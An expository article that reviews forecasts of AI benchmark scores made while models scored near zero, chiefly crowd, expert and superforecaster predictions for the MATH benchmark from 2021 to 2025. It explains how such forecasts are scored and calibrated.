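# Forecasts of AI benchmark progress made while models scored near zero, and how they fared

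## What a recorded forecast is and how its accuracy is judged

A forecast of AI progress is a written prediction of how well AI systems will do on a test by a certain date. Such forecasts are hardest to make when current systems fail almost every question, because a score near zero is consistent with both slow and rapid progress. In the summer of 2021, the best language model got about 7% of the questions right on MATH, a collection of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and a group of paid forecasters had to predict the best model's score almost four years later. The score could have stayed near 7% for a decade if the problems required something that no existing method could supply, or passed 50% within a year if models were a small step short of a skill that most of the problems share.

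Forecasters in tournaments, bets, markets and surveys have since made predictions when models had similar scores, and enough deadlines have passed to check many of those predictions. The question is whether people expect too little progress from a score near zero or too much, especially after the first successes. To answer it, we need some agreement on what a forecaster commits to and what would count as a mistake.

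### Benchmarks and scores near zero

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds that a research community has adopted the test as a shared framework and treats it as representing some ability. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies and found recurring doubts about whether benchmarks represent the abilities they are meant to, along with complaints that developers game the results. Someone forecasting a score can set aside the doubts about ability, since only the score matters, but has to consider gaming and how much developers will do to raise the score. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a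 benchmark of abstract puzzles.

The state of the art is the best score that any eligible system has reached by a given date. A near-zero score is roughly 10% or less on a test where guessing earns almost nothing. For a pass-or-fail goal, such as winning a medal, it means no success yet. The 10% line is a convention, and the condition about guessing matters more. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing earns 25%, so a model that scores 27% may know almost nothing. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) set up MATH so that the model has to write out a final answer, which a program compares with the correct one. Luck therefore contributes little to the score.

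A forecaster who sees a near-zero score cannot tell how far the model is from a high one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each AI system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and treats the score as an S-shaped curve in α(C − D), where the slope α depends on how widely the tasks differ in difficulty. If the curve is logistic, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor. If that factor is ten, successive gains take a model from 0.1% to 1%, 9%, 50% and 91%. On a test of 100 questions, the first gain adds about one right answer and the third adds about forty. A model that scores zero could therefore be three gains short of 50% or twenty. A model that scores 7% is a little over one gain short, but the forecaster still doesn't know how long a gain takes.

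Past scores are of limited help to a forecaster. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) finds that S-curves fitted to growing series tend to place the bend, the point where growth starts to slow, close to the present, though the true bend may be much later. A benchmark's ceiling is known to be near 100%, but the forecaster still has to estimate when scores will climb.

### What a forecaster commits to

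Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley who commissioned the 2021 forecasts on MATH, describes forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) as probability distributions over an outcome that someone can later determine. A forecast distribution spreads probability over all the possible scores, whereas a single answer such as "20%" gives too little to judge. The distribution's median is the score the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and its tails are the extreme scores, which the forecaster considers unlikely.

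Suppose two people both give a median of 20% for next year's best score, but one is 95% sure that it will be no higher than 30%, and the other is 95% sure that it will be no higher than 65%. If the result is 50%, both medians miss by 30 points, but the second forecaster had allowed for such a result, while the first had nearly ruled it out. This difference shows up in the percentile at which the outcome falls, which is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result at or below the one that occurred. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and the results landed at his 41st percentile on MATH and his 66th on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Neither percentile is unusual. But the best MATH score was already about 50% when he made these forecasts, so his task was different from that of the 2021 forecasters and probably easier.

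Resolution means deciding, under rules fixed in advance, what the outcome was. A typical question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), opened on July 4, 2022, closed to new forecasts on June 29, 2025, and was scheduled to resolve on August 29, 2025. The rules can change the answer considerably. For June 2023, Steinhardt used the highest credibly claimed accuracy of any system that met certain conditions, such as not training on the test questions, which was 69.6%. The research paper that reported this result also contained a method that did about 10% better, but it was trained on data the rules did not allow.

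Soon afterwards, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own programs reached 84.3%. One reader of Steinhardt's post said that nothing in the text of the Metaculus question excluded this result. Another replied that the original competitions' ban on calculators had always implicitly applied to the question, because a short script can try a thousand candidate answers and find the one that works. Both positions were reasonable, and the disputed score was nearly 15 points higher than the June result.

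### Scoring a forecast

Take an invented case. Forecaster A gives an event a 10% chance, forecaster B gives it 40%, and the event happens. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

- A scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81
- B scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36

A lower Brier score is better, so B beats A. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In base 2, its unit is the bit, and B scores log₂(0.40 / 0.10) = 2 bits more than A. If the event had not happened, A would have scored better on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.01 against B's 0.16 and a logarithmic score about 0.6 bits higher.

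Scoring conventions vary, so scores from different sources may not be directly comparable. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which gives a scale from 0 to 2, on which A would have scored 1.62. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) puts a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so lower is better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* leaves out the minus sign and uses natural logarithms, which makes B's lead about 1.39.

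Both scores are proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this to mean that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, under a rule where the score is the probability assigned to whatever happened. The true chance of a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who says 5% scores 0.80 on average, while one who honestly says 17% averages 0.72. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast has the better average. Brier similarly worried that weather forecasters could end up "playing the system" and predicting something other than what they expected.

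The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they treat outcomes that a forecast rated very unlikely, and many forecasts made while models scored near zero gave low probabilities to what later happened. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. On the logarithmic score, the second person does worse by more than 3 bits, and a forecast of 0% would receive an infinite penalty. For numerical questions, the logarithmic score uses the forecast's probability density at the outcome, and Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every distribution to keep the penalty finite.

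### Why one outcome settles little

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, events given 40% about four times in ten, and so on. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, so a single outcome can't settle whether A is calibrated. When A's 10% event happens, A may have been careless, or this may have been the one time in ten when such an event happens. The outcome is evidence for B, since it was four times as likely under B's forecast as under A's, which is what a lead of 2 bits means. But someone with good reason to trust A beforehand could still trust A afterwards, and it would take a run of cases to change that. If A had given each of twenty independent events a 10% chance and eight of them happened, a calibrated forecaster would see a result at least that bad about once in 2,400 tries.

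Brier's paper contains an early check of this sort, on 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The equivalent check for numerical forecasts uses the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome fell. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) describes the usual practice of plotting these percentiles for a whole series as a histogram. They should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, which is how *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) defines a calibrated forecast. A cluster near 100 would mean that results were often higher than the forecasters had thought likely.

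The outcomes in such a series have to be independent, but in AI they often aren't, because a single new model can raise the scores on several benchmarks in the same week. Adding forecasters doesn't solve this if they all predict the same outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey about 2025 in which 132 people gave usable 80% intervals for the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. The result fell within 76.5% of those intervals, which is close to the ideal 80%. But this is only one outcome, and most of the 132 might have missed together if the score had been 20 points higher.

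### Under-reading and over-reading

Under-reading a near-zero score means expecting less progress than later occurred, and over-reading a near-zero score or a first success means expecting more. Both have to be checkable, and how to check them depends on the form of the question.

When the forecast is a distribution over scores, an outcome above the median counts as under-reading and one below it as over-reading. The outcome's percentile measures how bad the miss was. For under-reading, the 60th percentile is trivial and anything beyond the 99th is serious. When the question is whether something will happen by a deadline, accuracy is judged by the probability the forecaster gave to what occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results this way for a 2022 tournament. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International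 Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters, generalists chosen for their strong records in earlier tournaments, had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field 8.6%. Both groups under-read, but the experts did better by about 1.9 bits.

Neither word implies a blunder, because even an ideal forecaster sees half of all outcomes land above the median. Evidence of a real tendency to err in one direction would be outcomes that fall mostly on one side of the median, or far out in one tail, across cases that do not all depend on the same few models.

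### Which forecasts count

A forecast counts here only if someone wrote it down before the outcome, in terms specific enough to check, and when the best score was near zero or nobody had yet succeeded. Requiring a written record excludes much of what people remember about who was surprised. In 2022 Steinhardt thought that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the hired forecasters did. A year later the experts' written predictions looked better than the superforecasters', and he noted that his earlier impression had come from hallway conversations.

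Requiring that questions have resolved excludes more forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, analyzed 111 AI questions on Metaculus, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. In the 2022 tournament, which covered pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons as well as AI, 38 of 172 questions have known outcomes so far. The resolved questions are not a random sample. A question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the deadline, so until then the resolved questions overrepresent fast progress.

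The starting score can change while a survey is still open. The FrontierMath score was 2.0% when the forecasts about 2025 began, and then OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI measured this score itself, and that Epoch's tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%. On either figure, only those who answered before the announcement were forecasting from a near-zero score. Forecasts made from higher scores, such as the later answers and Steinhardt's own from 2022, serve only for comparison.

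How a forecast was made also affects what it can show. In a paid contest, forecasters submit full probability distributions and earn money according to a scoring rule. The organizers of a tournament or an expert panel choose participants for their record or knowledge, and may have them debate before settling on a number. A public bet shows only that each side found the odds acceptable, which sets a limit on each side's probability but doesn't give the exact figure. In a prediction market, the price of a claim serves as the crowd's probability for as long as people are willing to trade on it. Surveys and personal forecasts reach many people who follow AI closely, but these people usually have little at stake except their reputations. An extrapolation by formula extends past scores along a curve, and the judgment is in choosing the curve.

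## The paid crowd contest on the MATH benchmark, 2021 to 2025

The crowd forecasts on MATH cover almost the whole useful life of the benchmark. Forecasters predicted the best score on four future dates. That score rose from about 7% at the time of the first forecasts to about 95% by the last of those dates.

Hendrycks and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and set aside 5,000 of them as the test. One of the shorter problems asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick if he has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is 7, with six pairs in two colors and one pair of yellows. The arithmetic is trivial, but a solver has to notice that the yellow marbles are interchangeable. Treating all six marbles as distinct gives 15, and forgetting the yellow pair gives 6.

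Six university students tried 20 of the test problems, with an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic slips. The best language model scored 6.9%. This was OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), after extra training on mathematical exercises. A version about a fifteenth of the size had scored 5.4%, so size seemed to help very little. When Hendrycks and colleagues had models write out their working before answering, scores fell. They concluded that large gains would need new algorithms, and their projection from model size supported this conclusion.

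### The contest and its forecasts

Steinhardt, who had helped create MATH, opened the contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. It closed at the end of September. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. A score counted if it appeared in a published paper or an official announcement from an industry lab. Models could write out their working before answering.

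Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 across the four dates. With 60 to 70 participants, that came to about $80 per person per benchmark, mostly for the later dates. Only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 was for 2022, and it covered six questions, including two Steinhardt had asked about computing power. If Hypermind split that money evenly among the questions, the MATH forecast for June 2022 was worth about $8 to the average participant.

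The crowd's median forecasts for MATH were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The odds of a right answer roughly double each year in these forecasts, as they would if capability grew steadily and scores followed an S-shaped curve. The crowd expected models to overtake the student who disliked mathematics within four years, although the test's creators saw no practical way to do so with existing methods.

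Steinhardt thought the crowd's forecast was bold. He had expected MATH to remain hard for some time, and he wrote in 2021 that he wasn't sure the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. The crowd's trend seemed consistent with 80% by 2028 or so, which he said "still just seems wild to me." But he decided that the forecasters were probably right and he was wrong. Eli Lifland, who took part in the contest, thought Steinhardt was deferring to the crowd too much. Lifland called MATH an extremely challenging dataset and predicted slower progress than the crowd did. Both men worried in 2021 that the crowd had read too much into a score of 7%.

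### Minerva and the one-day difference

On June 30, 2022, the day the first forecasts resolved, Google announced a language model called Minerva that scored 50.3% on MATH. The median forecast had been 12.7%, and the result was far outside the crowd's 90% interval.

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022), in *Minerva*, wrote that many people had expected such problems to require big changes in model design, access to outside tools or even a new paradigm. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, describe something more ordinary:

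1. They started with PaLM, a general-purpose Google language model. Its largest version has 540 billion parameters and scored 8.8% on MATH.
2. They continued its training on scientific papers and on web pages that contain mathematics. The usual cleaning of web text strips out formulas, so they processed the pages in a way that kept them intact.
3. Before each test problem, they showed the model four problems with worked solutions, which prompted it to write out its own steps. With one attempt per problem, it scored 33.6%.
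4. They had the model attempt each problem 64 times, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. This brought the score to 50.3%.

Voting of this kind can find the right answer even when most attempts fail, because wrong attempts usually scatter over many answers while correct ones agree. If 25 of 64 attempts at the marble problem give the correct answer, 7, while 20 give 15 and 19 give 6, then 7 wins the vote even though 39 attempts were wrong.

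Lewkowycz and colleagues repeated the procedure at three sizes, with more attempts per problem (256) for the two smaller models:

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

With a single attempt, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which had more than 60 times as many parameters. Most of the gain therefore came from the mathematical training data and the voting. Other researchers had already published both the voting method and prompting with worked steps, and Lewkowycz and colleagues name the dataset as their main novelty. Writing out steps had lowered scores in 2021, so a forecaster looking at those scores could hardly have foreseen that it would be central to the best result a year later, with bigger models and better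 data.

On June 29, the best published score was still 6.9%, unchanged since March 2021. If the question had resolved that day, the crowd's median would have been almost 6 points too high. People would have concluded, as Steinhardt and Lifland had suspected, that the forecasters had expected too much progress rather than too little. Steinhardt said he was told the timing was pure coincidence.

But the published score on June 29 understated what models could do. In the Minerva paper, Lewkowycz and colleagues also report their own test of davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available model. It scored 19.1%, above the crowd's median, but nobody had yet published its score on the full test. If the question had resolved on June 29, the crowd's forecast would have looked too high, mainly because of what researchers had chosen to test and publish by then.

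The coincidence affects only the first date. The crowd's median for June 2023 was 21%, and Minerva would have far exceeded that even if Google had announced it months later.

### The other three benchmarks

The contest also covered MMLU, the collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and two computer vision tests. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognize what is happening in a video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a system can still recognize small photographs that an attacker has slightly altered to mislead it.

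| Benchmark | Crowd median for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, while the other two fell inside, though some way from the middle. With calibrated intervals and independent results, two or more misses out of four would happen about 5% of the time. The results were not fully independent, because MATH and MMLU both depend on general progress in language models. Still, the MMLU miss did not depend on the June 30 coincidence, because DeepMind's Chinchilla model had set that record in March.

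The crowd slightly overestimated progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, although it greatly underestimated progress in language models. Steinhardt found the shortfall on CIFAR-10 somewhat worrying, since resistance to attack is a safety property and the other three benchmarks measure capability. Only MATH started near zero, so the contest gives just one example of a forecast made at that stage. The best MMLU score was already about 50% when the contest opened.

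### Were these forecasters simply bad at it?

Steinhardt considered in 2022 whether the contest showed only that Hypermind's participants were careless or unskilled, and this explanation has some support. The prizes were small. Most forecasting contests of this kind had been about geopolitics, so the participants may have known little about machine learning. One person who took part in both this contest and the 2022 tournament thought the Hypermind forecasters were less well informed. That person also recalled that the site displayed each benchmark's current score, which may have pulled uninformed guesses down toward it. Lifland complained that the prize pool discouraged people from sharing their reasoning, because winnings came at other participants' expense.

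The platform also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Lifland said that the limits varied arbitrarily between questions and made both his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been. This is a serious defect in a contest meant to measure people's uncertainty. The crowd's range for 2025 was about 40% to 60%, and nobody can now tell how much of that narrowness was real confidence. The percentile at which a result fell is therefore less informative here than usual.

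The cap doesn't explain the medians. Nor does it explain the error in Lifland's own forecast for June 2022, which was narrower than the site allowed. He later said he would have put more weight on high scores if the site had let him combine several curves, but he thought it 90% likely that the result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. He called his prediction quite poor. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a more flexible interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval.

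Lifland had a strong forecasting record. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, he reports that he ranked first on the overall leaderboard of INFER, a forecasting site where about 50 professionals competed in the 2021 season. His team there, Samotsvety Forecasting, came first in each of the site's first two seasons.

Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. He chose the group for its record and its interest in AI, paid a high hourly rate and had its members use software that accepted a distribution of any shape, so the complaints about Hypermind don't apply to this forecast. Yet Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of what Samotsvety expected for 2026. The group's median for 2026 must therefore have been below 50%, while the Hypermind crowd had given 52% for 2025. Samotsvety's forecast was further off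 despite the better pay, better tools and greater knowledge of AI. Lifland belonged to the group, so the two forecasts are not entirely independent of his, but they make it hard to blame the platform for the whole error.

Alexander Wei, one of Steinhardt's doctoral students in 2021, predicted an even lower best score of 30% for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. This comes from Wei's own account in July 2025, which *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reproduces. By then Wei worked at OpenAI and was announcing its olympiad result, and a story about low expectations made that result look better. Wei's account therefore deserves less weight than a forecast publicly recorded at the time. It is consistent with the doubts Steinhardt published in 2021 and with his recollection that at least one person had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could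 do.

A better forecast was probably possible. After the Minerva result, a reader of Steinhardt's review pointed to LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. Very few people had tried to do well on MATH by mid-2021, so the reader thought forecasters should have spread their probability more widely, with more than a 5% chance of a score of 80%. The reader admitted to saying this with hindsight. No surviving forecast from 2021 has a distribution that wide.

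### The second round, from 50%

Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, set out the reasoning behind his own forecasts for the following June. Most of it came from a one-hour meeting with his research group. He approached the MATH score from several directions:

- **Possible improvements.** The 62-billion-parameter Minerva got the right answer, with sound reasoning, at least once in 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems. Majority voting found it on only 43%, so a better way of choosing among attempts could add a lot. More training data, better prompts and a better-trained model could each add a few points. If a large lab tried to raise the score, Steinhardt expected a gain of about 21 points, to 71%.
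- **The past trend.** The score had risen by nearly 3 points a month since March 2021. At that pace it would reach 85%. On other benchmarks a big early jump had usually given way to slower progress, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which again gave 71%.
- **The chance that nothing happens.** From how often labs had published major language models and mathematical work, he estimated a 12% chance of no significant progress at all.

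Steinhardt then raised his median to 73%, toward the Metaculus crowd's forecast of 74%. Hypermind's crowd forecast 64.1%. He gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and another 10% to a score above 90%. He would also judge any ambiguous result, which he called "a bit sketchy."

The result in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. All three medians were within 6 points of it, whereas the crowd's median had missed by almost 38 points the year before. The error also shrank when measured in odds. In the first year, the actual odds of a right answer were about seven times what the crowd's median implied. In the second year, Steinhardt's median overstated the odds by less than a fifth.

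In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt judged that Hypermind did best of the three on MATH, because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result. But Hypermind was far too low on MMLU, where its July median was 72.5% and the result was 86.4%. Overall, he ranked Metaculus first, himself a close second, and Hypermind last. Hypermind's participants did worse despite having an extra month, since their forecasts closed in mid-August. A reader asked whether some entries dated from 2021 and had never been updated, which would explain part of the error.

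Steinhardt went on to check whether he had been right for the right reasons. The 69.6% came from OpenAI researchers who had given GPT-4 additional training on mathematics. His rough accounting of the gain is as follows:

| Source of the gain over Minerva | Steinhardt's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Training the model on step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer | +8 points |
| A larger model | +5 |
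| A better balance between model size and training data | +4 |
| More general training data | +2 |
| Less additional training on mathematics than Minerva had | −1 |

He had listed better step-by-step reasoning, larger models and better-balanced training as possible sources of improvement, and had guessed fairly well how much each would add. He had forgotten that new models would also train on more data, and that a new system could be worse than the old one in some respects. He had thought a better method than majority voting was the most promising improvement, but the rules disqualified it. If it had counted, the result would have been above his median instead of below it. This breakdown is partly guesswork because OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4.

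This is decent evidence that careful forecasting of a benchmark is possible once forecasters have a working system to examine. By July 2022 Steinhardt's group could see which mistakes Minerva made, how often it came close and which parts its developers had left unfinished. Forecasters in 2021 had almost nothing like this. Progress was also slower in the year after the 2022 forecasts. From June 2022 to June 2023 the odds of a right answer grew by a factor of about 2.3, close to the yearly doubling that the crowd had expected in 2021, compared with a factor of nearly 14 in the ten months or so after the first forecasts.

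### The last two dates

The best score was 69.6% in June 2023 and could not fall after that, so the 2021 median forecasts for the next two years were already certain to be too low. The table compares those forecasts with the median forecasts made on Metaculus a year later. Where a later score sets only a minimum for the result, the table gives that minimum.

| Date | Hypermind median, 2021 (best score 6.9%) | Metaculus median, July 2022 (best score 50.3%) | Best score |
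| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | 83% | at least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8% |

The last figure comes from a separate question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, in which Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to predict the top score by the start of 2025. It resolved at 94.8%. OpenAI had announced a score of about 95% for its o1 model in September 2024. In 2021, Steinhardt had been amazed that the crowd's trend might lead to 80% by 2028, and models passed that level more than three years before then.

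Barnett's question opened on December 13, 2021, when the best published score was still 6.9%, so its earliest forecasts were made while models scored near zero. Metaculus displays a community forecast of 95% beside the result. That forecast dates from when the question closed, months after the o1 announcement, so it does not show what people expected in December 2021.

All of these comparisons are affected by whether a model may use a calculator. Minerva worked without one, as did the students in the original human test. In the dispute over GPT-4's 84.3%, one reader who had helped collect the human scores defended the ban on calculators. This reader traced the rule to a comment from early 2022 under a Metaculus question on MATH before 2025, apparently Barnett's. Another reader objected that the calculator program runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a model could in principle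 contain a calculator. The first replied that people's brains compute too, and exams still forbid calculators.

A looser rule would probably have made the 2021 forecasts look worse, and sooner. Lewkowycz and colleagues mention earlier work in which Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, solved MATH problems using outside software. If such results had counted, the best score might have risen above 6.9% well before Minerva, and the one-day coincidence would have mattered less.

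The Metaculus crowd's July 2022 forecast for June 2025 was also too low, by at least 7 points, compared with at least 43 points for the 2021 crowd's forecast for the same date. Near the ceiling, though, a gap in points understates the error. The Metaculus crowd expected the best model to fail about one problem in eight, and by the end of 2024 it was failing about one in nineteen.

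## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and domain experts, and later expert panels

The Hypermind contest did not show whether people with better forecasting records, or with more knowledge of AI, would have expected faster progress. A tournament in the summer of 2022 asked both groups the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and half were domain experts. Most of the experts worked in universities, research labs and think tanks, and only some specialized in AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. That tournament was about geopolitics, so the label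 doesn't imply knowledge of machine learning.

### How the tournament worked

The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, so they built the tournament around discussion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main steps. Participants first submitted forecasts on their own, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each superforecaster group then merged with an expert group, and the combined group debated the questions again before its members resubmitted their forecasts. Forecasts became final on October 31.

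The organizers rewarded accuracy on questions with near dates. Many questions, however, concerned risks as far ahead as 2100, too distant for prizes to depend on the outcomes. For distant questions, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting other forecasters' answers. They also gave participants an incentive to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

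Participants gave probability distributions for the best MATH score in 2024 and in 2030, and forecast the year in which an AI system would win gold at the mathematical olympiad. In September 2025, the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers the questions that had resolved. The last two columns of the table give the probability each group assigned to what happened.

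| Question | Position in June 2022 | Near zero? | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 6.9%, then 50.3% from June 30 | Only at the very start | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 67.5% | No | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Guessing earns 25% | No | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | No success yet | Yes | 2.3% | 8.6% |

QuALITY is a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long passages. Superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question.

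Only the olympiad row shows forecasts made while models scored near zero. The MATH figures must come from the later stages of the tournament, when the best score was already 50.3%, because the superforecasters initially gave less than a 5% chance to any score above 55%.

The probabilities for the benchmarks are also harder to interpret than the olympiad figures. If they mean the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, the QuALITY result was close to the middle of the experts' forecasts and the MMLU result was at about their 75th percentile, which is not far off. But the MATH figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence. The experts' final distribution for 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%, and the best score at the end of that year was 94.8% under the rules of Barnett's Metaculus question. The experts therefore gave about a 5% chance to a score that high,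 rather than the reported 21.4%. The institute may have used an earlier cutoff or a lower qualifying score, or combined the individual forecasts in a way that left more weight in the tails. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages, since both groups' forecasts were compared with the same result.

The expert forecasts may have left out some of the best-informed people. One participant knew how well GPT-4 did on MMLU many months before the public did, and declined to forecast that question and some others. Another commenter on Steinhardt's review thought this was a waste, because a forecasting contest should welcome inside information. A third replied that anyone who learns a secret under a confidentiality agreement has a duty not to use it.

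### An accidental experiment with Minerva

The tournament's timing created something close to a natural experiment. Google announced Minerva on June 30, 2022, just before many participants submitted their first forecasts. The median submission date was in July for initial forecasts and in October for final ones.

The superforecasters' initial forecasts for 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had already achieved. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6%, so a result they had thought very unlikely for 2024 arrived at least six months before that year began. Steinhardt attributed their low forecasts to a failure to anticipate Minerva, and allowed that some may have run out of time in the first stage. The experts' initial forecasts were much higher, but he noted that they may simply have heard about Minerva in time.

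By the final stage the superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's review of the Hypermind contest as a warning not to underestimate future progress. But the superforecasters had also spent weeks in discussion, partly with experts whose initial forecasts were higher, so nobody can separate the effect of the news from that of the experts' arguments.

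Still, the initial forecasts are valuable because they show what people with excellent records expected when the score was, in effect, 7%. They were no more prepared for a jump than the Hypermind crowd had been a year earlier. They seem to have changed their forecasts only after learning of a working system, either directly or from colleagues.

Steinhardt compared the groups in August 2023, before any of the tournament's MATH or MMLU questions had resolved. He used the latest Metaculus forecasts as a stand-in for the outcomes, on the grounds that they had an extra year of information. Metaculus gave these chances that the 2024 results would exceed each group's 95th percentile, where 5% would be ideal:

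| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| Tournament AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | – |

Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, close to the experts' 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%. He attributed his wider interval to practice, since most novices make theirs too narrow. He ranked Metaculus and himself above the tournament's AI experts, followed by its superforecasters and, last, Hypermind.

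Steinhardt's ranking used Metaculus forecasts in place of actual outcomes, which favors Metaculus and anyone who agrees with it, and he was one of the forecasters he ranked. But the institute's later results support his ranking of the experts above the superforecasters on AI. The best MATH score at the end of 2024 was a fraction of a point below the experts' 95th percentile.

### Climate forecasts and simple rules

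If superforecasters were merely slow to believe in technological change, they should have underestimated other technologies as well. The tournament has 38 resolved questions, and those on climate technology show the opposite error:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecaster median | Expert median | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
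| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Direct air capture is an especially good comparison because it too was close to zero. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the real figure, and the experts' was 60 times. Forecasters in the same tournament therefore greatly overestimated one technology that had barely started and greatly underestimated another. A plausible reason is that carbon capture needs large plants, which take years to finance and build, while Google needed only a few more steps to make Minerva from a model it already had. Two climate questions can't establish that explanation, but they are evidence against a general bias toward caution.

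They also help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

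The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two mechanical rules. The no-change rule predicts that each quantity will stay the same, and the trend rule extends its recent growth. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

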